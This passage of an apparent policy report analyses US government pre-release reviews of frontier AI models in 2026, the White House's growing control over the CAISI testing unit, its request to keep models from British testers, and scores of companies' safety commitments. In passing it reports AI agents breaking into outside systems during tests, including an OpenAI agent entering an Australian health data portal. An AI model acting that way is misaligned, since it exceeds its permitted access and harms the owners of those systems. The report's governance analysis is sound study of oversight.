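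If OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone on June 26, as Altman said publicly, the request had delayed general access by 13 days. OpenAI used the time, since it had planned two more weeks of attacks on the model by human testers before the wide launch. The delay was close to what Altman had predicted in his memo, which suggests that officials kept to an understanding about timing despite having no written procedure.

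The White House rejected the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the June order's clause against mandatory licensing and called all testing and meetings voluntary.

This is hard to fault as a statement of law, because OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching in June, but it leaves out much of what happened. The White House had asked for a limit that OpenAI did not want, the commerce secretary wanted other agencies to approve the model, and OpenAI announced its launch date on the day the source reported clearance. That timing fits either a company waiting for permission or one that had agreed to a round of tests and launched when they were over. The two explanations differ only in what OpenAI would have done if officials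 had still said no, which it never had to decide.

### A framework that only some companies had seen

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix security flaws with private companies. According to Income Magazine, a source told CNBC that a new mechanism would make the White House a coordination centre that decides which organisations could test or use the newest models. On July 21 Google announced that it had given the government early access to its model 3.5 Flash Cyber, so early access now extended beyond the two companies whose models had caused the alarm.

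The White House finished the framework that was supposed to replace this improvisation, but it did not disclose the text, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, The Next Web). On August 4, officials went through the draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

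On September 1 the group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for records it had requested in August under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction. It did not ask the court to stop the reviews, so even after a complete victory the government could continue them, though under rules that others could read.

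A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the signatories argued secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Stan also cites Semafor's report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Forlini's sources, however, placed "a variety of smaller companies" at the August 4 meeting. Both accounts could be true if few smaller firms attended, or if those that did were not building open models.

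The complaint about large developers may help explain why companies comply. A developer that knows the rules can prepare a model to meet them and tell its customers that the government has looked at it, which a newcomer cannot do. OpenAI might therefore submit its models because doing so gives it an advantage, even if it is neither frightened nor especially public-spirited.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 was the first large test of the new framework that outsiders could observe. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cyber capability, meaning that under the right conditions it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. The company had delayed the launch for an unspecified period to add safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger protections against misuse by customers and unauthorised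 actions by the model itself.

OpenAI submitted Astra for the government's review. In an Axios interview, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it." He expected working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to matter more as models improved.

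Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. He declined to describe the process because he did not want to misstate its "nuances" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), but he called it "a very good partnership". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the review is explicitly not preclearance and that Europe has no check before release.

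OpenAI praised the testers, but readers would need the testers' own report to learn what they found and whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. The testers did get to review the model before launch, which UK AISI did not with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one has reported that the review caused OpenAI any difficulty, so it is little evidence of what the company would do after a bad result.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
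|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls after the launch | Asked for limits before the launch | Reviewed the model before the launch |
| Rules in place | June order; no framework yet | June order; no framework yet | Unpublished framework |
| Legal force | Binding | None | None |
| Who had access at first | Nobody during the withdrawal | About 20 companies, with government involvement in the list | Selected businesses, with no reported government approval of each one |
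| Wait for wider access | Two to four weeks for Fable 5 | 13 days | Days, according to OpenAI |
| What the developer said | Disputed the controls | Agreed, but objected to the process | Praised the process |

OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but the government seems to have intervened less. The framework may have given officials enough confidence to stop picking customers. OpenAI may also have anticipated what officials would ask for. It limited the first release to certain businesses without any reported request, kept the most advanced cyber functions for approved partners, and had the wider version refuse such tasks. OpenAI also told a Fortune reporter that the slow start would help it find enough computing power for a very large model. Of these explanations, only greater confidence among officials would count as a success for the framework.

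OpenAI's tone also changed between June and September. People say "of course" about things others are entitled to expect, and Perry and Tucker treat such language as a sign that a company accepts a rule. But in June OpenAI had complained about government control over access to the model, and it had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month without objecting. Altman may have praised the September review because it no longer included the part he disliked.

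The contacts continued into the winter and widened. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, at the meeting that set the accord's deadlines, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". By then, the developers and the government were making joint statements about how worried the public should be. Such statements are useful if the assessment is right, but they also make either side less likely to contradict the other in public.

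### How far to trust the record

Much of this history relies on anonymous sources. An unnamed official described Sacks's call. The report that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 came from a single source, and the White House denial also came from an unnamed official. Several news outlets repeated The Information's account of Altman's memo, but their repetition does not confirm it.

Other parts of the account are better documented. OpenAI confirmed the request, the limited preview and its reluctance. Lutnick signed a letter, Trump signed an order, and anyone could see when Fable 5 became unavailable and when it returned. The dates are therefore more reliable than the claims about motives, which are the main source of disagreement.

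The people who spoke to reporters also had their own interests. Officials who favoured the order had a reason to blame Sacks for its collapse. OpenAI's side had a reason to say it had worked with the government from the start, since this set it apart from Anthropic.

These events took place in one country, under one administration, in less than a year, and most of them involve two developers. Google's early access for 3.5 Flash Cyber adds a third company, but the case is brief. Fortune's reports on the summer's reviews mention no developer that declined to take part, but this is weak evidence that none did, because nobody has to announce a refusal.

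### Four readings of the sequence

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, had already talked to Fortune about "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the system since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. They are separate critics with different politics, so the charge no longer depends only on Conner's two articles.

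GPT-5.6 fits this reading best because OpenAI had finished the model but put off its general launch while officials considered it. The dates somewhat weaken the Center's further argument that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to everyone else. OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials in late May, before the controls existed, so the controls cannot be why it started cooperating, though they may well be why it then accepted terms it had not expected and did not like.

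Someone who favours the Center's view could answer that the threats began earlier, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic around the beginning of March. The Center stresses that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate. On that view, none of OpenAI's conduct in 2026 came before the threat. This is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because cooperation at any date would count as a result of fear.

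The Center also says that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. The June controls are a poor example, because Axios traces them to Amazon's warning rather than to a refused review, and the Center concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same. The Center is more convincing about what the system would allow. The president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family had invested, or secretly call one political party a trusted partner and not the other, although nobody has shown that he has done either.

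Frazier and Rozenshtein defend voluntary review but object to the lack of settled rules. In May they warned that without the order, officials would get access to models through back channels on terms set case by case, and that a government without a process would overreach in a crisis. Events in June were much like what they had warned about, even though Trump had signed the order by then. The order was not enough without the procedures it called for, which were still two months away.

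Frazier and Rozenshtein would predict Astra's smoother path after August, but one launch is weak evidence. The framework also falls somewhat short of what they recommended, because it is unpublished and they wanted rules that people could contest. They looked to Congress for stability. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after he testified in 2023, but that getting Congress "to do big things" now appeared very hard.

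Ball, who had written with Frazier in favour of a period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models, is also among the critics of informal licensing. The two positions are compatible, because one can want officials to test models and still object to them choosing the customers.

Sacks's prediction about licensing resembles the Center's diagnosis, although he wanted the government to have a smaller role and the Center wants Congress to define that role better. He feared delays, and the known delays from government action were 13 days for GPT-5.6 and two to four weeks for Fable 5. Delays of that length matter when competitors release models every few weeks. OpenAI complained that the preview kept its best tools from many people, including those defending computer systems, which is a serious objection when the model is better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them.

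In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it said came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed innovation. Kimi K3 is weak evidence against the reviews, because GPT-5.6 was already on general release and a few weeks' wait before a launch does not stop a developer from training its next model. Developers caused some of the year's delays themselves. OpenAI postponed Astra to add safeguards and later chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Sacks's argument would be stronger if the government began to use the full 30 days for every model, or if developers trained less because they expected to wait.

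The government may simply have responded to a danger. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly and so probably had a good reason for raising the alarm. The controls ended once Anthropic had improved its security, which is how an emergency measure should end. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety, told Gold that a government may certainly recall a dangerous model, but he thought this government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

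Carson seems right to distinguish the power from the way officials used it. Judging the June controls as an emergency measure would require knowing what Amazon found, how soon somebody could have exploited it, and whether a narrower step would have worked. If the problem was a flaw in the safeguards, the controls also fitted it badly, because a ban on foreigners does not stop American hackers. Anthropic's complete withdrawal dealt with that, but officials had not asked for it in the letter.

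An emergency is a less convincing explanation for the limits on GPT-5.6. Officials had known about the model for a month, and OpenAI's tests had produced no working attack on a browser. Precaution is enough to explain a request for more testing, but it explains less well why officials needed to review each of about 20 customers, unless they thought the customers themselves were a security risk. If officials had based their strictness on capability alone, they should have been stricter with Astra.

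### Telling willingness from fear

OpenAI would have submitted Astra whether it believed in outside review or feared another set of export controls, so we can infer almost nothing about its motive from the submission. For example, suppose we initially consider the two motives equally likely, and that a willing company submits its model 95 times in 100 and a frightened one 99 times. Seeing a submission would then raise the probability that fear was the reason only from 50 percent to 51 percent.

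Suppose the government credibly gives up the threat, and a willing company would still submit 90 times in 100 but a frightened one only 30. Starting again from equal chances, a submission would lower the probability that the company is frightened to 25 percent, and a skipped review would raise it to about 88 percent. Whatever the exact figures, it is easier to infer a company's motive when the two kinds of company would act differently.

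A court ruling or a statute could make it harder for the government to use export controls against a model that is already on sale. If developers kept up their reviews afterwards, fear of those controls would no longer explain why. A new president with no interest in the subject would provide a similar test. Researchers would still have to account for other threats. The Pentagon can still refuse to buy from a company, and it reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra launched, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

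Some evidence of why developers cooperate could come sooner. If a developer gives British testers access as early and deep as it gives American officials, it has some reason other than fear of American export controls, which the British cannot impose. A company that asked officials to test an open-weight model would be doing more than required, since the August framework reportedly exempts such models. Evidence could also come from developers telling the government about unwelcome results that officials had not asked for, since a company acting only out of fear has reason to answer only the questions it is asked.

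The most direct evidence for the licensing charge would still be a developer refusing a review and then facing export controls a week after its launch, on grounds that officials had not applied to others. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may help uncover such a case, because it seeks the names of the participating companies. Anyone could compare that list with the year's launches to see which developers had stayed out, then check what happened to them.

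## What happened to the government testing bodies

CAISI's testers had already been told to stop publishing their assessments of AI models when they examined GPT-5.6 in early July. Their director resigned two weeks later. The unit had never been independent of the president because it was part of the Commerce Department, and during 2026 the White House gained more control over its leadership, publications and reporting lines.

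### Changes of director

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and a later secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade it by announcement in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out his plans to turn the institute into a centre for "standards and innovation". Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

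In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the unit's director, but he was out within days. Accounts of his removal differ. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, says Burns was already leading the unit when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. It adds that some officials felt the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says he lasted four days and was removed because of his ties to Anthropic.

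The feud explains Burns's removal better than his conflict of interest does, though that explanation rests on the impressions of unnamed officials. Officials could reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer's models, but they must have known where Burns had worked when they chose him, so this doesn't explain why they changed their minds. Burns had no time to deliver an unwelcome finding, so the government wasn't punishing him for one, but his removal did show his successors how quickly a director could lose the job.

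Security of tenure matters because a director who reports a problem suffers the consequences at once, while the harm from an unreported problem may never be traced to anyone. If a superior can dismiss the director without giving a reason, staying quiet is safer. A fixed term would reduce this risk, as would requiring the government to state its grounds for dismissal, but neither would stop a superior from cutting the unit's budget.

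Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the Commerce Department's statement in April had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The department gave CyberScoop no further explanation. There is no evidence that anyone forced him out. A temporary director may find it easier to report bad news because he has less of a career at the unit to protect, but developers and officials can wait for him to leave.

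Arvind Raman became the unit's acting director while continuing to run NIST, its parent institute, which he had led since June 30. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so almost sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* on November 8.

CAISI is also small. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, an average of about two a month if it did them all after signing its first agreements in August 2024. That is a respectable pace for a small unit, but the count doesn't show how deep the tests went or what developers changed as a result.

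In a policy paper in June, OpenAI argued that CAISI should have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could carry out sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading companies. Developers that accept outside review would want a competent reviewer, but they may also have preferred testers they knew to security officials who might delay their launches. OpenAI's support for CAISI is therefore only modest evidence that it felt obliged to undergo review.

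### The halt in publication

In the week after Trump signed the June order, the *Journal* reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. White House officials also told it to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

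The *Journal*'s sources were anonymous. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

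Despite the halt, the unit published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17, about an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It was similar in general abilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and in cyber abilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Its safeguards let users get help with developing cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models CAISI used for comparison. But the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

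CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and published it nine days later, with its methods and margins of error, so it could still produce a public report quickly. The choice of model probably mattered more. A critical report on a Chinese model poses little risk to American officials, while one on GPT-5.6 could have embarrassed those who were about to clear it. In late November, the assessment was still the only news item on the unit's NIST page, which showed no comparable report on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

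The stated reason for the halt, the need to put an order into effect, also became weaker with time. The White House had finished the order's main task, a testing framework, by August. That same month, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the unit was still not publishing its research.

Publishing reports supports a norm because third parties can notice when a developer breaks it. If CAISI normally published a report on each major American model, customers or journalists could ask why a new model had none. In the repeated game described earlier, a developer with a discount factor of 0.8 will keep consulting only if at least a third of skipped reviews are discovered.

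The unit has good reason to keep some results secret, since a precise account of what a model did with its safeguards removed could help an attacker. But it could leave out the technical details and still publish that a review took place, its dates, what access testers had and whether the developer made changes. The GLM-5.2 report also shows that the unit can describe cyber capability in general terms.

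Taking down the May announcement would not have cancelled the agreements, and copies of it survive. The announcement was useful to outsiders mainly because it listed the companies, which let people see which developers were missing and ask about them. It also named CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Seven weeks later, two White House offices, rather than CAISI, made the request to limit GPT-5.6.

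### Closer to the White House

On October 12, CNA carried a Reuters report, based on an article in The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the unit, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the unit jointly with him about six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was removed. If that is right, the White House did not simply take the unit from an unwilling department. The invitation would also explain why Cairncross was giving instructions to a Commerce office in June. But a Commerce official has an obvious reason to say that the secretary shared control rather than lost it.

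Then in November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. This may be the same arrangement or a wider one. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

An informal reporting line is harder to supervise than a formal transfer. On paper, CAISI's staff still answer to the director of NIST. A congressional committee that suspected someone had softened an assessment would naturally question the director, even though the instruction might have come from a White House aide whose role isn't on any organisation chart.

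A White House official defended the change, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the unit's leaders closer to the officials who make decisions about AI. The confusion over Fable 5 in June supports this argument. Test results are of little use if they arrive after a decision, and testers who work near the decision-makers can explain what an uncertain result means. Supporters also expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps money. It might gain influence over developers too, because ignoring its findings would mean ignoring the White House.

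The unit would gain this influence over companies but become less independent of the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. Critics fear that officials could change or mute findings to please the industry. Nobody has publicly identified a finding that officials changed, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of one while the unit's assessments remain unpublished.

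It is also doubtful whether the unit has gained the prominence its supporters expect. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders come from the intelligence services, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department. CAISSI's senior officials could therefore move into the White House and still have little access to the people with the most authority over AI.

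CAISI's official duties give it a conflict of interest even without any interference. Besides testing models, it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. Publishing evidence that an American model was dangerous would be awkward for CAISI, because foreign regulators could cite that evidence to justify regulating it.

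In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are setting up internal teams and hiring outside evaluators. One role is classified work, for which private evaluators often lack the clearances. A company also cannot end a government unit's contract after a bad report, though under a voluntary system it can stop submitting models.

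A tester that reports to the executive can still be useful. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That agency is also part of a department run by a cabinet secretary. Because it publishes its methods and results, others can buy the same car and repeat the test, which makes it difficult for a superior to alter a finding unnoticed.

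AI testing lacks some of these protections. Outsiders can't get hold of an unreleased model, and there is no standard test for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that makes a serious mistake while booking a flight but still ends up with a correct booking. Testers therefore have to examine every step. Without a standard method, a softened conclusion can pass for an honest difference of judgment. CAISI would probably gain more independence by publishing a fixed method and applying it to every model than by moving to another building.

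### What the British institute received

UK AISI, set up in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Google gave it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro late. But AISI had not missed a pre-release evaluation with Anthropic until September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The British institute did not test Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on September 1 for approved partners only, though American testers had access to it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and trade, in a letter that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The *Financial Times*, citing British officials, had taken the Mythos decision as a sign of a "wider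 protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

On September 24 Politico reported a more specific cause. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relays its report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

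The request is fairly well documented. Politico had two sources, one of whom defended the policy, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg for *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request's effects are less clear. Anthropic appears to have complied, but the evidence is that it kept Mythos 5.1 in the United States, and that model came out more than three weeks before the report. No one has said publicly when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have had other reasons for restricting the model. Its launch post suggests that officials were involved. Enikos, a Greek news site that retells the Politico article, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

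OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, so the American policy cannot have been a complete ban on British testing. OpenAI may have shown Astra to the Americans first and left the British enough time to test it, or the request may have come later.

It is also unclear whether the institute tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. ITPro counted them as further models the institute had missed, but said that this was unconfirmed and that neither company had replied to its questions. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with both companies. The public record for September therefore includes one model the institute missed, one it tested and three whose status is unconfirmed.

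The White House went first because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Several models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and on September 23 Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal in June. If a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, officials have a good reason to repair those flaws before more people have access to the model. This would justify delaying some models, but it is a weaker justification for a standing policy that covers all of them, including any that are no better at hacking than models already on sale.

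Even a short delay can make a second review much less useful. Suppose a developer has a finished model 42 days before launch and each institute needs 28 days to test it. If they test at the same time, both finish two weeks before launch. If UK AISI must wait for the American institute to finish, it has 14 days, half of what it needs. If the American review also starts a week late, UK AISI has seven days. A developer could therefore bypass UK AISI without refusing it access to the model.

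Politico described the companies as having to choose between withholding their models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. Displeasing the White House is much riskier, because the American government took Fable 5 off the market in June, while UK AISI can't forbid a release. A company acting only out of self-interest would therefore withhold its models from UK AISI.

The British government did little to discourage that choice. Officials played down the request and stressed how closely the two countries were working together. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety, and Trump had dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham had diplomatic reasons to avoid a quarrel, so his government may have held back even if it thought developers had obligations to the institute. Still,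 a company will find it easier to withhold another model if nobody objects the first time.

### Why a second reviewer matters

A reviewer abroad limits the first reviewer's power because officials in Washington cannot dismiss the foreign reviewer's director or stop its publications. Suppose an American unit under pressure would disclose a serious problem 20 percent of the time and a British one 80 percent, independently of each other. If both test the model, the chance that at least one discloses the problem is 84 percent, compared with 20 percent for the American unit alone.

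Now suppose UK AISI sees a model only when American officials allow it. If they allow this for half of the models, chosen at random, the chance falls to 52 percent. If they withhold exactly the models in which their own testers found serious problems, it falls to 20 percent, and UK AISI adds nothing in the cases where a second review would matter most. Its larger budget doesn't help it test models it can't access.

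The British institute has its own reasons for caution. It answers to a government that wants good relations with Washington, and it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so it may worry that publishing a damaging report would jeopardize its access to the next one. But its pressures differ from CAISI's, so the two are less likely to stay silent about the same problem. De Zoete's letter also put the missing Mythos review on the public record within weeks of the launch, which made it easier for others to ask about the next model.

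The American request also makes it harder to infer developers' motives from British access, because a developer that gives the British institute late access may only be doing what the White House asked. The clearest sign that a developer valued outside review for its own sake would now be an effort to persuade American officials to let both institutes test at the same time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly reported such an effort.

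## Counting compliance across companies and releases

Press reports and company announcements leave gaps, so several groups have applied one checklist to many companies, including those that never made the news. Their results depend heavily on what companies choose to publish and on how the scorers treat companies that publish nothing.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company could control its own score by deciding what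 to disclose.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13.3 percent. To earn the point for outside testing, a company had to describe an organised exercise in which independent experts attacked its models. A bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, did not count. Eight of the 16 companies earned the point: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing all the dangers listed in the commitments. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the government, on the basis of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

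Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each answered yes at random half the time would agree on about 50 percent. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team then discussed the 117 items on which the two scorers disagreed.

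The published scores are inconsistent in places. The paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets none of the three points in one version and all three in the other. For Amazon, the researchers found "no relevant evidence" of outside red-teaming, but under another indicator they noted that Amazon had reported using it and had not given the results. Amazon's statement may have had too little detail to earn the point, but it was some evidence. If Amazon deserved the point, the count for outside testing would be nine of 16.

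Under the rule against news reports, press coverage of OpenAI's reportedly hurried tests of GPT-4o could not lower its red-teaming score, and the company received full marks on evidence from a period that included those tests. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if other conduct contradicted it. Their scores therefore measure how much good practice a company has documented rather than how often it broke a promise.

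The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the ten other companies. Members may copy one another's practices, as one would expect if a norm were spreading among them. But the commitments also fit members best. Several of the other companies hardly develop models at all, and the researchers doubted that it made sense to ask such companies to protect model weights.

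### How to score silence

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero if their search found nothing. They acknowledged that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could get a zero for something it had done privately.

Adobe, for example, met 11 of the 30 indicators. The researchers judged its actions insufficient on nine others and found no relevant evidence on the remaining ten, so its score depends on how those ten are counted.

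| Treatment of the ten silent items | Calculation | Adobe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as breaches | 11 of 30 | 36.7% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 20 | 55.0% |
| Count them as kept | 21 of 30 | 70.0% |

If the other 20 judgments are right, Adobe kept between 36.7 and 70 percent of its commitments. The middle figure leaves out the silent items, so it may not be the best estimate. It relies on Adobe behaving as well where it publishes nothing as where it publishes something, but companies tend to publicise what they do well. Leaving out silent items also rewards secrecy, since Adobe could raise its score to 100 percent by withdrawing the documents behind its nine failures.

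Leaving out items with no relevant evidence also affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic had only two such items, so its score rises from 80 to 85.7 percent. Adobe's score rises more, which reduces Anthropic's lead from 43 percentage points to 31.

Counting silence as a breach is reasonable if the aim is to make companies publish more, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they consult outsiders, because it counts a company that tested privately the same as one that didn't test.

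Items that don't apply to a company raise a similar problem. Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it received all four points for watermarking by default. Without those four items, its score would be 76.9 percent instead of 80.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

A company's silence is easier to interpret when it has promised to publish something. The firms that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A signatory that had published nothing by then had broken that part of its promise, whatever it was doing in private.

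METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published. In early 2025 it included frameworks from at least ten of the 16 signatories and from Magic, which had not signed. In the same period, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, said that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise.

Meta and xAI were also on METR's list. The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project asked whether the company had done everything it promised. Under The Midas Project's test, a company that kept all but one part of its promise fails, just like a company that did nothing. People could therefore cite METR's result to argue that the Seoul commitments worked, or The Midas Project's to argue that they failed.

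A published framework is also only a plan. The Seoul text let each firm decide how much to involve outsiders, so a company could publish its framework on time and never consult any.

### The AI Safety Index

As of June 3, 2026, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had both signed at Seoul, still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. It draws on public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned.

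The institute chose seven outside experts to read the evidence and give letter grades, though not every expert graded every subject. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, the subject that includes outside testing.

The Future of Life Institute recorded missing information as "not mentioned" or "no public mention" and left the experts to interpret it. On the treatment of whistleblowers, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. It received an F for risk assessment, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which disclosed nothing about such tests.

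Outsiders can't recalculate the index's grades, because the experts could weigh the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. They can recalculate the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues published a reason for each one. Another of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so an overall grade partly reflects a company's position on policy, though the grades for risk assessment do not.

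The experts' criticisms are more directly relevant to executive pressure than the grades are. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind had no clear authority for safety decisions. They found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment, and that xAI had not defined who decides. These gaps in written rules don't show that any leader has overruled a reviewer. Still, an outside tester has little protection if its warning goes to an internal group that the chief executive can ignore.

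Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode. It cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. According to the Future of Life Institute, some made pausing depend on what competitors did.

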